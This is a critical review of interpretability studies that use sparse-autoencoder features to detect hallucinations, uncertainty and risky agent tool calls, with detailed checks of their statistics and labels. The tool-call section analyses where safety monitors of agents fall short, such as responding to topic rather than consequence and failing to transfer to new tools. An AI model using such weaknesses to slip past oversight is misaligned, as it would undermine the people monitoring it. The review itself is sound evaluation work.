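The two groups differed significantly at layer 0 (p = 5.3 × 10⁻²⁶) and layer 12 (p = 5.8 × 10⁻⁵), with stronger rivalry for ambiguous questions. These p-values are not reliable because the test treats all 44,850 pairs of the 300 features as independent observations. Each feature appears in 299 pairs, and every correlation in a group comes from the same 200 questions, so a few unusual questions could shift thousands of correlations at once. A better test would be to shuffle the ambiguous and unambiguous labels among the 400 questions many times and check how often the shuffled data give a difference as large as the real one.

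Even if the p-values were valid, the effects would be tiny. With 44,850 pairs in each group, the layer 0 result means that a random correlation from the ambiguous group is lower than one from the unambiguous group about 52% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. At layer 12 the figure is about 51%. Gemma Scope's residual-stream SAE for layer 0 reads the hidden state after attention and feed-forward processing have each run once, so the layer 0 result does not support Harshavardhan's interpretation that the uncertainty exists before any such processing.

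The encoder formula in the study is also incomplete, because it applies plain ReLU without the JumpReLU thresholds of the Gemma Scope SAEs. If the code did the same, many of the 300 features would be inactive under the SAE's own thresholds, as in the earlier example where plain ReLU turned on feature 1. The error might be only in the written formula, and checking the published code could settle that.

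The study steered at layer 10, where the gap between the two rivalry scores was largest, although the test had found no significant difference there. For each of 20 rival pairs, it added the difference between the two decoder columns to the hidden state and counted how often the answer changed on 50 ambiguous questions. At the lowest strength, 20% of answers changed, against 14% with a random direction, and the rival direction had more effect for 15 of the 20 pairs. The random baseline was the average of ten random directions, rescaled to length 1. This amounts to a single random direction, so it doesn't show how much random directions vary. The effect may also not be specific to rivals, since the difference between any two active features might change more answers than a random direction does. Random pairs of active features would be a better control.

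Rivalry was a worse monitor than the model's own confidence. Correlations can't be computed from a single question, so Harshavardhan substituted the 5th percentile of the cosine similarities between the decoder columns of the 50 most active features at layer 10. This measure predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.689, against 0.808 for softmax confidence, the probability of the model's top token. Both figures are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the test left out questions of middling entropy, which are likely to be the hardest to classify. The measure may also have little to do with competition, since two features can have opposing decoder columns without ever suppressing each other. The study shows at most a modest correlation with correctness, and I would not call it evidence that features compete when a model is unsure.

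### What suppression and steering can establish

If suppressing a feature changes the output, the part of the hidden state that the suppression removed mattered for those prompts. If the output doesn't change, the same information may be in another feature or in the reconstruction error, the model may use the feature only on a different kind of task, or the feature may be a false positive. In the earlier absorption example, suppressing the general "destructive command" feature on a command that drops a table would do nothing, because the feature is already inactive there.

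Steering shows that a direction can change the model's behaviour, but not that the model normally uses it for that purpose. The unknown-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B therefore has the strongest evidence for a role in refusals, because adding its direction increased refusals and removing the direction from the weights reduced them. No other feature in these four studies has equally good evidence from both adding and removing its direction.

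Random controls are necessary, and they need to match the tested features in how often and how strongly they activate, as well as in number. Removing a feature that is active on most tokens, or has large activations, will change the output more, whatever the feature represents. Even a good control does not prove that the SAE found the model's own features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared trained SAEs with versions whose feature directions or activation patterns were constrained to random values. On a test of causal editing, the random versions scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72.

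Refusals and entropy are easy to measure, but the Qwen and Llama experiments show that both can fall while the model gets worse or more overconfident. Showing that an intervention improved the model therefore requires counting right and wrong answers before and after it, including right answers that became wrong.

*From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful attempt to do this, and its result is sobering. The researchers studied Gemma 3 1B and 4B on eight multiple-choice datasets. They selected features that predicted errors, screened out those that mostly tracked surface cues such as the option letter, and kept 55 for their main experiment. They edited each feature separately on test questions where it was active, setting it to zero or to its average, or raising it by one, two or four standard deviations. These changes are much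 gentler than steering at twice the length of the hidden state.

Of 41,280 edits to the tokens of the question or the answer options, 35 turned a wrong answer into a right one and 36 turned a right answer into a wrong one. The 35 corrections came from only 14 feature-question pairs. The selected features corrected a larger share of wrong answers than random active features (0.19% against 0.06%) and caused larger shifts in the gap between the right answer and the strongest wrong one. On the final token of the prompt, however, the random features shifted that gap more. The direction of the effects was also unstable when Nourbakhsh and colleagues reworded the prompt or reordered the options.

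Yet classifiers trained on SAE features from that same final token distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.715. A feature can therefore be useful in a monitor even when editing it does not correct the model. A successful edit also does not show that the feature will be active before the next wrong answer.

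## Tests of hallucination detection on held-out answers

Most held-out tests of such monitors target hallucination, a loose term for fluent output that is false or that its source does not support.

### RAGLens: checking an answer against its documents

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system finds relevant documents and puts them in the prompt for the model to answer from. RAGLens, the detector from Xiong and colleagues, checks whether those documents support the answer (grounding).

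RAGLens uses features from only the answer's tokens. Each token's hidden state depends on the documents earlier in the prompt, so a feature can respond to a mismatch between the answer and the documents. In one example, a news article said that eligibility for a medal began on "January 1", and the model's summary added the year 2021. A feature of Llama-3.1-8B was strongly active on the invented year. The activation dropped when the researchers edited the article to say 2021, but stayed high when they edited it to say 2023. The feature seems to respond to a conflict with the source, though the researchers tried this on only a few examples, chosen because the feature was active there.

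For the main test on Llama2-7B, the SAE reads layer 15 and has 131,072 features, of which 192 are active per token. RAGLens retains the 1,000 features that carry the most mutual information about the label, then fits its additive model:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + … + f₁₀₀₀(z₁₀₀₀)

Here p is the estimated probability that the answer is unsupported, zⱼ is the highest activation of feature j, and fⱼ is a step function with at most 32 levels, learned for that feature alone. Suppose β₀ is −1, a feature for unsupported numbers adds 1.8, and a feature that is active on well-supported words subtracts 0.4. If the other features add nothing, the total is 0.4, so p is about 60%. The model cannot learn that one feature matters only when another is inactive.

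Replacing the additive model's curves with logistic regression on the same 1,000 features lowered AUROC from 0.819 to 0.766 on summaries, from 0.884 to 0.847 on question answering, and from 0.845 to 0.801 on turning structured data into text. More flexible classifiers, which can learn interactions between features, also did worse than the additive model.

### What the max-pooling theorem shows

The earlier formula for the information in a feature's maximum comes from a theorem. The theorem assumes that tokens are independent, that the feature's strength when active does not depend on whether the answer is supported, and that the feature is seldom active more than once in an answer. The maximum then mostly shows whether the feature was active at all. For an answer of T tokens, the probability that it was active is about T × p₁ if the answer is unsupported and T × p₀ if it is supported. Under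 these assumptions, the information grows in proportion to the length of the answer and to the square of the gap between p₁ and p₀.

An exact calculation for the earlier 100-token example also gives 0.018 bits, but the formula fails for more common features and longer answers. For activation rates of 1% and 0.5% in answers of 1,000 tokens, the formula gives 0.60 bits. Such a feature is active at least once in more than 99% of answers of either kind, so knowing whether it was ever active gives only about 0.003 bits. The size of the maximum activation would add some information, but the theorem does not cover that case.

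The theorem also does not show that the maximum is better than the sum, since the two are nearly always equal if a feature is almost never active twice in an answer. The evidence for pooling comes from an experiment in which using only the last token lowered AUROC to 0.751 on summaries, 0.810 on question answering and 0.830 on data-to-text.

Accuracy also depends on which activations the detector uses. On Llama-3.2-1B, detectors that used pre-activations had an accuracy of 0.781 on RAGTruth (described below), against 0.761 with the final activations. On another dataset, TofuEval, the accuracies were 0.687 and 0.564. The theorem does not apply to pre-activations, because they are not zero on most tokens. A detector that uses them therefore benefits from the SAE's directions but not from its sparsity.

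### Scores against other detectors

Xiong and colleagues used two benchmarks with human labels. RAGTruth has nearly 18,000 responses from several models, which the researchers divided into training and test sets. Dolly is much smaller, so they fitted the detector on one half, tested it on the other and then swapped the halves. These are the AUROCs on answers that the two Llama models wrote themselves:

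| Detector | RAGTruth, 7B | Dolly, 7B | RAGTruth, 13B | Dolly, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGLens | 0.841 | 0.876 | 0.896 | 0.857 |
| ReDeEP (reads the model's internal activity) | 0.746 | 0.795 | 0.824 | 0.842 |
| ITI (looks for a truthfulness direction in attention heads) | 0.671 | 0.549 | 0.850 | 0.653 |
| P(True) (asks the model whether its answer is true) | 0.709 | 0.619 | 0.850 | 0.642 |

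RAGLens has the highest score in every column. Its lead is large on RAGTruth with the 7B model but only 0.015 on Dolly with the 13B model. Many of the reported Dolly accuracies are multiples of 1/99 or 1/100, so that test set probably has about 100 answers. The standard error of an AUROC of 0.857 would then be about 0.04, which makes the Dolly lead weak evidence that RAGLens is better there.

Some of the other baseline scores look unreliable. Perplexity (how low a probability the model assigns to its own text) and length-normalised entropy each have the same scores for the 7B model as for the 13B model, to four decimal places. This is implausible for answers from two different models and suggests a copying error. The comparison with these baselines should be rerun, because they take little compute and are the uncertainty measures a new detector most needs to beat.

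Other methods that use internal activity also do well. The detectors in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) use signals from a separate model that reads the finished answer. With Gemma-2-9B as the reader, the best detector scored 0.840 on RAGTruth answers from Llama-2-7B, almost the same as RAGLens. Xiong and colleagues also replaced the SAE features with raw entries of the hidden state. Performance was about the same when they kept many entries, but it fell faster than with SAE features when they kept few. This suggests that the SAE mainly helps by concentrating the signal in fewer numbers.

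Detection worked best at layers near the middle of the model for summaries and question answering, and the choice of layer mattered little for data-to-text. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025), which trains a linear probe on hidden states from Gemma 2 models, similarly found that performance plateaued across the middle layers.

### How well RAGLens transfers

RAGLens was much less reliable on data from a different source. The next table gives AUROCs for Llama2-7B detectors, each trained on one dataset and tested on all three:

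| Trained on | Tested on RAGTruth | Tested on AggreFact | Tested on TofuEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 0.881 | 0.802 | 0.764 |
| AggreFact | 0.533 | 0.833 | 0.612 |
| TofuEval | 0.775 | 0.616 | 0.785 |

The detector trained on RAGTruth transferred well, scoring only 0.02 to 0.03 below detectors trained on the target dataset. RAGTruth covers three tasks, while the AggreFact subset contains only summaries written by older models and the TofuEval subset contains only meeting summaries. The detector trained on AggreFact performed close to chance on RAGTruth, and its 13B version scored 0.467, slightly below chance. Within RAGTruth, a detector trained on summaries scored 0.825 on question answering, while one trained on data-to-text scored 0.539 on summaries.

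The only baseline in these transfer tests was the model's own step-by-step judgment of the answer, which scored between 0.48 and 0.58 and is easy to beat. Xiong and colleagues did not test ReDeEP or a dense probe on the same shifts, so it is unclear whether SAE features transfer better than other signals.

RAGLens can also check text that a different model wrote, because the Llama model reads that text as input. The critical survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that this does not show that the other model has the same features.

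### A warning sign that is not a cause

One of the most predictive features in Llama-3.1-8B is active just before unsupported ages and dates. In a case study, suppressing this feature produced the error instead of preventing it. The model had written "at the age of" about a person whose age the source did not mention. With the feature set to zero, it continued with "25", and with the feature raised to 20, it wrote "an unspecified age". The same pattern appeared with a release date, except that the model wrote a vague "in the future" at zero and invented a year when the researchers lowered the feature to −20.

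Xiong and colleagues suggest that the feature reflects the model's awareness of a possible hallucination. Two examples are too few to establish that, but they are more consistent with the feature being a warning signal than a cause of hallucination. Other features became active only after the model had generated the unsupported words, so they could help detect the error but not prevent it.

### HalluSAE: ranking features by their push towards the wrong answer

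RAGLens selects features by how well they predict the label, whereas *HalluSAE* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) selects them by their estimated effect on the model's output. *HalluSAE* uses the selected features to detect factual errors in short answers from Gemma-2-9B. Its SAEs come from Gemma Scope and have 131,072 features and an L0 of about 30.

The researchers first choose a range of layers. At each layer, they average the feature activations over the factual examples to get a centre, then measure the squared distance of every example from it. With three features, a centre of (2, 0, 1) and an example at (2, 3, 0), the squared distance is 0 + 9 + 1 = 10. The gap at each layer is the average distance of the hallucinated examples minus that of the factual ones. The range starts at the first of three consecutive layers in which this gap grows, and ends where the gap is largest. This gave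 layers 23 to 35, over which the gap rose from 5,862 to 121,245.

Chen and colleagues interpret this rise as a phase transition, a sudden shift from a stable factual state to an unstable wrong one. But squared distance also depends on the size of the activations, which varies between layers. If activations at layer 35 were 4.5 times as large as at layer 23, the gap would grow about 20-fold even if right and wrong answers were no easier to separate. Dividing each layer's gap by its typical distance would show how much of the rise comes from larger activations.

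The second step ranks the features in those layers. For each question, the researchers take the first-order effect of a feature on the output and compare two tokens:

score = activation × (push on the wrong token − push on the right token)

Suppose a feature has an activation of 2, and each unit of activation raises the wrong token's logit by 0.3 and lowers the right token's by 0.2. Its score is 2 × (0.3 + 0.2) = 1. The researchers average these scores over the training set and keep the top 100 features. In the third step, they train a logistic regression with a lasso penalty on the activations of those 100 features.

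This selection needs the right answer and a specific wrong answer to every training question. After that, the detector uses only activations, so it can score a new answer without an answer key. But the method cannot select features for tasks with no single right answer, such as advice or summaries. It also works best when the two answers differ at one clear token, whereas "1993" and "1997" may share all their tokens but the last. For questions the model answered correctly, the study does not report which token served as the wrong one.

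### HalluSAE's results

The researchers trained the detector on HaluEval, a benchmark of hallucinated and factual answers, and tested it on held-out HaluEval answers and on 4,000 answers to TriviaQA questions. Both test sets are half right and half wrong. The second is a test on shifted data, because the detector never saw TriviaQA in training. The AUROCs were:

| Detector | HaluEval | TriviaQA |
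|---|---|---|
| HalluSAE | 0.929 | 0.804 |
| HaloScope (small neural network on hidden states from several layers) | 0.844 | 0.789 |
| SAPLMA (linear probe on layer 35) | 0.791 | 0.643 |
| Semantic entropy (disagreement among ten sampled answers) | 0.628 | 0.719 |

HalluSAE beats HaloScope, the strongest baseline, by 0.085 on HaluEval, a gap probably too large to be chance even with only 360 test answers. On TriviaQA the gap is 0.015. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the SAE, because the detectors also use different layers. When Chen and colleagues restricted HalluSAE to layers 29 to 41, close to HaloScope's 30 to 40, it scored about 0.78 on TriviaQA, roughly level with HaloScope.

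HalluSAE also reports its data splits and scores inconsistently. The main text describes an 80/20 split of the HaluEval data, while the appendix gives a 70/15/15 split in one place and a 20% test set (360 answers) in another. HalluSAE's accuracy on HaluEval is 82.8% in one table and 85.6% in another, and its TriviaQA AUROC appears as both 0.804 and 0.840. The layer range also seems to have been chosen using all 1,800 HaluEval answers, including the test set. This leak probably had little effect on the results, because random 80% samples of the data nearly always gave a range starting at layer 23. The inconsistent scores are more worrying, because the differences between them are larger than HalluSAE's lead on TriviaQA.

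### Why this does not show that the features cause errors

Chen and colleagues describe the selected features as "mechanistically responsible" for wrong answers because the features push towards the wrong token and a classifier trained on them predicts errors. The push is true by construction, since the researchers chose the features for it. It is also only an estimate that ignores everything later layers do with a feature's direction, which for a feature at layer 23 leaves out 18 layers.

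The second part shows a correlation. By layer 23 or later, the model may already have settled on a wrong answer, which would activate features that promote that answer. One of the study's clearest examples is a feature at layer 27 whose ten strongest activations all came from wrong answers that gave the year 1993. If the feature simply promotes "1993", it would also promote that answer when it is correct, and would predict errors in this dataset without being related to error in general.

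Chen and colleagues also compared their 100 features with random ones of similar strength, which scored 0.623 on TriviaQA. They took the gap as evidence of causal influence, but it shows only that the chosen features predict better. To test for causal influence, they could have suppressed those features on held-out questions, as Nourbakhsh and colleagues did with other features that predicted errors, but Chen and colleagues report no such test.

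### Competing features, and features used after the flag

*Ghost Tracks*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, tests an idea close to Harshavardhan's feature rivalry, that a model is more likely to hallucinate when several candidate meanings are active at once and none is clearly the strongest. Its detector, GhostTrack, has to link SAE features across layers because each layer's SAE has its own dictionary. It then measures how evenly activation is spread over the candidates and how far the strongest one leads. For example, activations of 8, 1 and 1 have a clear leader, while 4, 3 and 3 do not.

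On the question-answering part of HaluEval, GhostTrack had an AUROC of 0.903 with Phi-2, 0.722 with GPT-2 Medium and 0.650 with Qwen2.5-1.5B. The abstract describes the evidence as preliminary and correlational, and gives no baseline and no result on shifted data. The wide spread in scores could come from the models, their SAEs or the answers they were tested on, so the highest score is weak evidence of how well the method would work on a fourth model.

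SAFE (Abdaljalil, Pallucchini and colleagues, 2025) uses SAE features only after another detector has flagged an answer. That detector samples ten answers and measures how much they disagree. If they disagree too much, SAFE finds features that are active on the answer but not on the question, compares their published descriptions with the question, and adds a note for the model about what to consider or ignore. The model then answers again, for up to three rounds.

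The largest gain was for Llama 3 8B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Accuracy rose from 31.6% to 41.0%, a gain of 9.3 percentage points (29.45% in relative terms, the figure given in the abstract). With a different detector in the first stage, the gain was only 1.2 points. The corresponding gain for Gemma 2 9B was 1.8 points, about seven questions out of 400. SAFE beat chain-of-thought prompting, but the researchers did not compare its notes with notes from another source, such as keywords from the answer. The gains therefore can't be credited to the SAE with any confidence.

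One of SAFE's own examples shows that disagreement can fall while the answer stays wrong. Asked what enChIP is, Gemma first described a machine-learning platform and then, with the added notes, described a technology using microfluidic chips. The disagreement score fell from 2.16 to 1.1, but enChIP is actually a laboratory method for isolating a chosen stretch of DNA together with the proteins bound to it.

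### Who decides that an answer is wrong

Each of these tests depends on its labels, which came from different places:

| System | Test data | Source of the labels | Strongest baseline | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGLens | RAGTruth, Dolly | Human annotators | ReDeEP; ITI on RAGTruth, 13B | Yes, against a weak baseline |
| HalluSAE | HaluEval | GPT-4o, then human review | HaloScope | Yes, TriviaQA |
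| GhostTrack | HaluEval | Not given in the abstract | None given | None given |
| SAFE | Four question sets | Method not stated | Chain-of-thought prompting | Settings tuned on one set, used on all four |

Automatic labels can be badly wrong. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, compared them with human labels on 900 answers to 300 questions, a third of them written by Gemma-2-9B. The main problem is that "hallucination" is used for failures of both grounding, which they call faithfulness, and factual correctness. For example, if the reference answer is "Canberra" and the model replies "Canberra, which replaced Melbourne as the seat of parliament in 1927", the extra detail counts as a hallucination under a faithfulness standard because the reference does not contain it, but not under a factual standard, because it is true.

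People marked 114 of Gemma's 300 answers as factually wrong. The table shows the mistakes that several labellers made on the same answers. The last column gives the calculated AUROC that a monitor with a true AUROC of 0.80 would appear to have when tested against those labels, if the labelling mistakes were unrelated to the monitor's scores.

| Labeller | Right answers marked wrong | Wrong answers marked right | Apparent AUROC |
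|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, faithfulness prompt | 127 | 3 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.4, factual prompt | 16 | 17 | 0.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, faithfulness prompt | 29 | 9 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, factual prompt | 13 | 20 | 0.73 |
| Word overlap with the reference (ROUGE-L) | 26 | 46 | 0.65 |

With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 marked two thirds of Gemma's correct answers as wrong, so using a stronger judge model doesn't prevent such errors if the prompt sets the wrong standard. The human labels have errors too, although two annotators agreed well on a subset of 300 answers (Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

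Bad labels can also inflate a monitor's score when the monitor and the labeller respond to the same irrelevant property, such as answer length. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that answers of more than 100 tokens always fell below the usual word-overlap threshold, so they were labelled incorrect whether or not they were. On answers by a Mistral model to real Google queries, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.852 with word-overlap labels and 0.584 with labels from a GPT-4o-mini judge. The study reports this as a 45.9% drop, but it calculates that percentage from the lower score. Relative to the original score, the drop is 31%.

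Wrong answers also tended to be longer under the judge's labels, including in HaluEval. The length of a single answer alone detected Mistral's errors with an average AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.732 for semantic entropy. HalluSAE's researchers reduced this confound by balancing their HaluEval data for answer length. Xiong and colleagues did not report a length baseline for RAGLens, which needs one because it uses max pooling.

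Judge models can label short answers well when the prompt is clear. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini agreed with human labels on 95.3% of 1,853 TruthfulQA answers, after the researchers discarded 147 others that the judge labelled inconsistently. The judge marked 8.5% of the right answers wrong, often because they were hedged or incomplete, and these errors accounted for nearly all the disagreement. At that error rate, if a model were right 90% of the time, about 43% of the answers marked wrong would actually be right. A probe trained on such labels could learn to detect hedging, and testing it on answers labelled by the same judge would not reveal the problem.

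HalluSAE's labels are probably better than most, because a person reviewed every one and the answers averaged about five tokens or fewer, which leaves little room for extra detail. The researchers also removed 168 ambiguous cases, such as numbers without units and partly correct answers, though a monitor in ordinary use would have to score such cases too.

RAGLens needs human labels for long answers based on documents, which are harder to label correctly. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) describes a second annotation of 408 RAGTruth test examples that raised the number of hallucinated passages from 86 to 865. Several passages can come from one answer, so the number of mislabelled answers is smaller than the number of missed passages, but some of RAGLens's apparent false alarms may well be real errors that the first annotators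 missed. A detector trained on the original labels may also have learned which errors annotators tend to notice, such as invented dates, and this would raise its score on test data whose labels miss the same errors. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), individual annotators of long-context RAG answers were only about 77% accurate even after two rounds of training.

Judges also disagree about RAG answers. Xiong and colleagues measured how often Llama2-7B's 450 RAGTruth answers were unsupported. GPT-4o put the rate at 38%, Llama-3.3-70B at 44% and OpenAI's o3 at 64%, while two people who checked 45 of the answers put it at 71%. The three models and the human checkers all found that the rate fell after the model revised its answers using RAGLens's warnings, so the direction of that result is fairly reliable. AUROC is more sensitive to disagreement between judges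 because it depends on which answers are labelled wrong. Valjakka and colleagues recommend checking any automatic labeller against a small human-labelled sample that applies the intended standard. Relabelling a few hundred test answers in that way would show whether leads as small as 0.015 between the detectors here hold up.

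## Reading risk in tool calls, financial documents and production traffic

Hallucination detectors score answers, which a person can still check before using them. Companies also want monitors for agents that act, software that recommends trades and text that customers type. Three applied studies use SAE features in these settings. Their labels record which tool an agent calls, whether an annual report contains a risky fact, and whether a word is personal data, but not whether any harm occurred.

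### A monitor that runs before each tool call

At each step, an agent's model either replies or writes a tool call, a short piece of text that tells the surrounding software to do something, such as run a search or send an email. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, built two monitors that run just before each step. One predicts whether the step needs a tool, and the other predicts whether the next tool call is low, medium or high risk. They tested the monitors on OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Google's Gemma 3 27B.

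The data came from NVIDIA's Nemotron function-calling dataset, which contains multi-step agent conversations. For each step, the researchers gave the model the full context up to the decision. They averaged the hidden states over the last 32 tokens, encoded the average with public SAEs at six layers of GPT-OSS or four layers of Gemma, and joined the features into one list. The risk monitor keeps 1,000 features per model and feeds them to a logistic classifier with three outputs.

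Averaging before encoding favours steady features over brief ones, so the monitor is better suited to detecting the topic of the last few sentences than to detecting a single alarming word.

### Risk tiers taken from tool names

The researchers assigned each tool to a tier according to keywords:

| Tier | Tools | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 920 | Searches and lookups that change nothing | Financial data access |
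| Medium | 27 | Limited writing or creation | write_file, run-code, create_room |
| High | 21 | Logins, outgoing messages, dangerous commands | modifypassword, deleteaccount, sendemail, python_exec |

These tiers are a rough guide to consequences. Running code counts as medium risk through one tool and high risk through another. Listing the files in a folder is harmless but counts as high risk if the agent uses shell-exec, while overwriting an important file through write_file counts as medium.

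If the tool's name determines the label, a program that looks up the name would reproduce every label. The agent's software could run that lookup after the model writes the call and before executing it. Tatsat and Shater write that monitors of outputs and logs detect an action only after it has happened, which is true of logs but not of this check. A hidden-state monitor would be more useful than the lookup if it could distinguish dangerous uses of a tool from harmless ones, but labels taken from names cannot be used to test whether it does.

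### How well the risk monitor works

On 987 held-out tool calls, the GPT-OSS monitor gave these results:

| True tier | Predicted low | Predicted medium | Predicted high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (876 calls) | 818 | 40 | 18 |
| Medium (42 calls) | 16 | 24 | 2 |
| High (69 calls) | 17 | 3 | 49 |

The monitor was right on 891 calls (90.3%). Always answering "low" would have been right on 876 (88.8%), so accuracy is a very poor measure of how well the monitor detects risk. Gemma's accuracy was 88.5%, compared with 86.7% for always answering "low".

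Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three tiers, is more informative. It is 0.70 for the GPT-OSS monitor and 0.31 for always answering "low". The main results table gives 0.64 for the monitor, but the counts above match the 0.699 in the appendix.

For the high tier alone, the monitor caught 49 of 69 calls (71%) and raised 20 false alarms among the other 918 (2.2%). Gemma's monitor caught 61 of 89 (69%), with 30 false alarms among 915 (3.3%). So the signal is real and similar in two unrelated models. The study does not report whether the researchers kept each conversation entirely within either the training or the test data. If they did not, the scores are probably too high, because steps from the same conversation share most of their text.

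### What happens when high-risk calls are rare

High-risk calls made up 7% of the test but are probably rarer in practice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used a Claude model to classify about a million tool calls made by customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Irreversible calls overlap with the high-risk tier but are not the same category.

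The next table applies the GPT-OSS monitor's two rates, 71% of high-risk calls caught and 2.2% false alarms, to 10,000 tool calls:

| Share of calls that are high-risk | High-risk calls | Caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% (as in the test) | 700 | 497 | 203 | 71% |
| 1% | 100 | 71 | 216 | 25% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 7 | 218 | 3% |

If 1% of calls were high-risk, only about a quarter of alarms would be correct. That estimate is based on 69 high-risk calls and 20 false alarms, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 37%. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more high-risk calls. Tatsat and Shater report only the predicted tier, so their results don't show the size of that tradeoff.

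### What the risk features respond to

The risk monitor's five strongest features in Gemma all concern passwords and logins, with labels such as "usernames, passwords, authentication". Tatsat and Shater suggest that the monitor picks up cues about an action's consequences from the surrounding context. The features could also just be detecting the topic, because several high-tier tools register users or change passwords, and people who need those tools talk about passwords.

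If the features respond to a conversation's topic rather than its consequences, a customer who asks how long a password should be could trigger an alarm, while a request to email a confidential file to a stranger might not. None of Gemma's five features concerns email or commands, although both are in the high tier. One way to separate topic from consequence would be to compare conversations about passwords that lead to a harmless lookup with ones that lead to a password change.

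The list for GPT-OSS makes less sense. It has one feature for password generation, but the others have labels such as "motivation / overcoming challenges" and "coordinates, measurements, data". Two of the five are also among the top five for predicting whether a step needs a tool, so they probably don't represent risk. In Gemma's list, feature 10,969 appears at both layers 40 and 53 with nearly the same label. The two layers have separate dictionaries, so a copying error seems more likely than a coincidence.

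The researchers also set top features to zero and reran the classifier, but only on ten steps per model and only for the tool-need monitor. With GPT-OSS, removing the ten strongest features flipped 4 of the classifier's 10 decisions, so the true rate could be anywhere from 12% to 74%. With Gemma, removing 200 features flipped 1 of 10. The test changed only the classifier's inputs, not the language model. It confirms that the classifier relies on its most heavily weighted features, which is nearly true by construction. Tatsat and Shater say that it does not establish what controls the model's own tool calls.

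### Missed calls, and a different benchmark

The tool-need monitor was 75.3% accurate for GPT-OSS on data where about half the steps need a tool. When GPT-OSS ran through the held-out conversations, it failed to call a tool on 343 steps that needed one, and the monitor flagged about 258 of them (75%). It flagged about the same share (74%) of all steps that need a tool, so the signal is no weaker when the model fails to call one.

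Alerts for missed tool calls would still be wrong fairly often. The monitor raises a false alert on 23% of steps that need no tool. If that rate holds when the model rightly answers directly, about 890 such steps would produce roughly 208 false alerts alongside the 258 correct ones, so about 55% of alerts would be right.

Tatsat and Shater then applied both monitors, unchanged, to the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public test of tool use with a different format. The tool-need monitor agreed with the correct decision on 87.7% of steps for GPT-OSS and 77.7% for Gemma, and they conclude that this signal transfers. Their other figures point to a less flattering reading. GPT-OSS itself missed 10.8% of needed calls, made unnecessary calls on 56.3% of the remaining steps, and made the right decision on 83.6% of all steps. If a share q of the steps need a tool, then

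0.108q + 0.563(1 − q) = 1 − 0.836

This gives q ≈ 0.88, and Gemma's figures give the same value. Always answering "tool needed" would therefore have agreed on about 88% of steps, the same rate as the GPT-OSS monitor and ten percentage points higher than Gemma's. These results don't show that the monitor is useful on the new benchmark.

The risk monitor transferred worse, agreeing with the researchers' tiers on 46.6% of steps for GPT-OSS and 43.7% for Gemma. One trading conversation illustrates the problem:

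| Correct tool call | Tier | Monitor's probability of "high" |
|---|---|---|
| Place an order | High | 98% |
| Get order details | Low | 67% |
| Cancel an order | Medium | 81% |
| Get account information | Low | 84% |
| Create a support ticket | Medium | 98% |

The monitor rated every step as high risk. On the Nemotron data, by contrast, it gave lookups of company accounts less than a 1% probability of being high risk. Tatsat and Shater recommend recalibrating the thresholds for each new set of tools. That would reduce the number of alarms, but a harmless account lookup would still score higher than cancelling an order. Correcting the order of the scores needs new training data.

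### Dense probes on the same task

In the appendix, dense probes did better than the SAE probes on every measure for both models on held-out Nemotron data. Macro-F1 for risk was 0.80 with the dense probe and 0.70 with the SAE probe in GPT-OSS, and 0.86 and 0.67 in Gemma. The GPT-OSS dense probe caught 64 of 83 high-risk calls, with 8 false alarms among 881 others. If 1% of calls were high-risk, about 46% of its alarms would be right, compared with 25% for the SAE probe. The totals differ, so the two probes were not tested on exactly the same calls, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

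On the Berkeley benchmark, the dense probes did better on risk for both models and on tool need for Gemma, while the SAE probe did better on tool need for GPT-OSS. Tatsat and Shater defend SAEs as a way to show an auditor which features led to an alarm, but do not claim that SAEs make the monitor more accurate.

### Content the model reads and content it uses

The missed tool calls suggest that a hidden state can hold information the model does not act on. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Reading Is Not Using*, studied this gap in financial documents, with much tighter control. They started from the annual reports of twelve US companies and wrote one risky paragraph for each, such as a debt agreement whose limit the company has nearly reached. They also wrote five neutral paragraphs of the same length to go in its place. The measure of use is

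use = P(sell) with the risky paragraph − average P(sell) with the five neutral ones

where P(sell) is the model's probability of recommending that investors sell. They then lengthened each document from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens with unrelated accounting and legal text, so that nothing about the company changed. In separate runs, they asked the model what the document said about the risk.

For the feature analysis they used the base version of Qwen3.5-9B with SAEs from *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a public suite from the team that builds the Qwen models. For this model it has an SAE at each of the 32 layers, with about 64,000 features and 50 or 100 active per token. Liu and Liu picked the 24 features whose average activation differed most between risk sentences and other sentences in a separate labelled collection. They fixed this list before looking at any results, which avoids the selection bias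 that affects many feature studies. They then added up the activations of the 24 features at two places, the risky paragraph and the last token before the recommendation:

| Document length (tokens) | Change in P(sell) | Companies for which the model could state the risk | Risk features at the paragraph, relative to neutral text | Risk features at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | +3.2 points | 12 of 12 | About 60 times | No difference |
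| 32,000 | +0.1 points | 12 of 12 | About 30 times | No difference |
| 128,000 | +0.4 points | 12 of 12 | About 30 times | No difference |

The two long-document effects are no larger than the effect of inserting an irrelevant paragraph. The features' activation at the risky paragraph stayed about the same at every length, so the drop from 60 to 30 times presumably comes from higher background activation on the neutral text.

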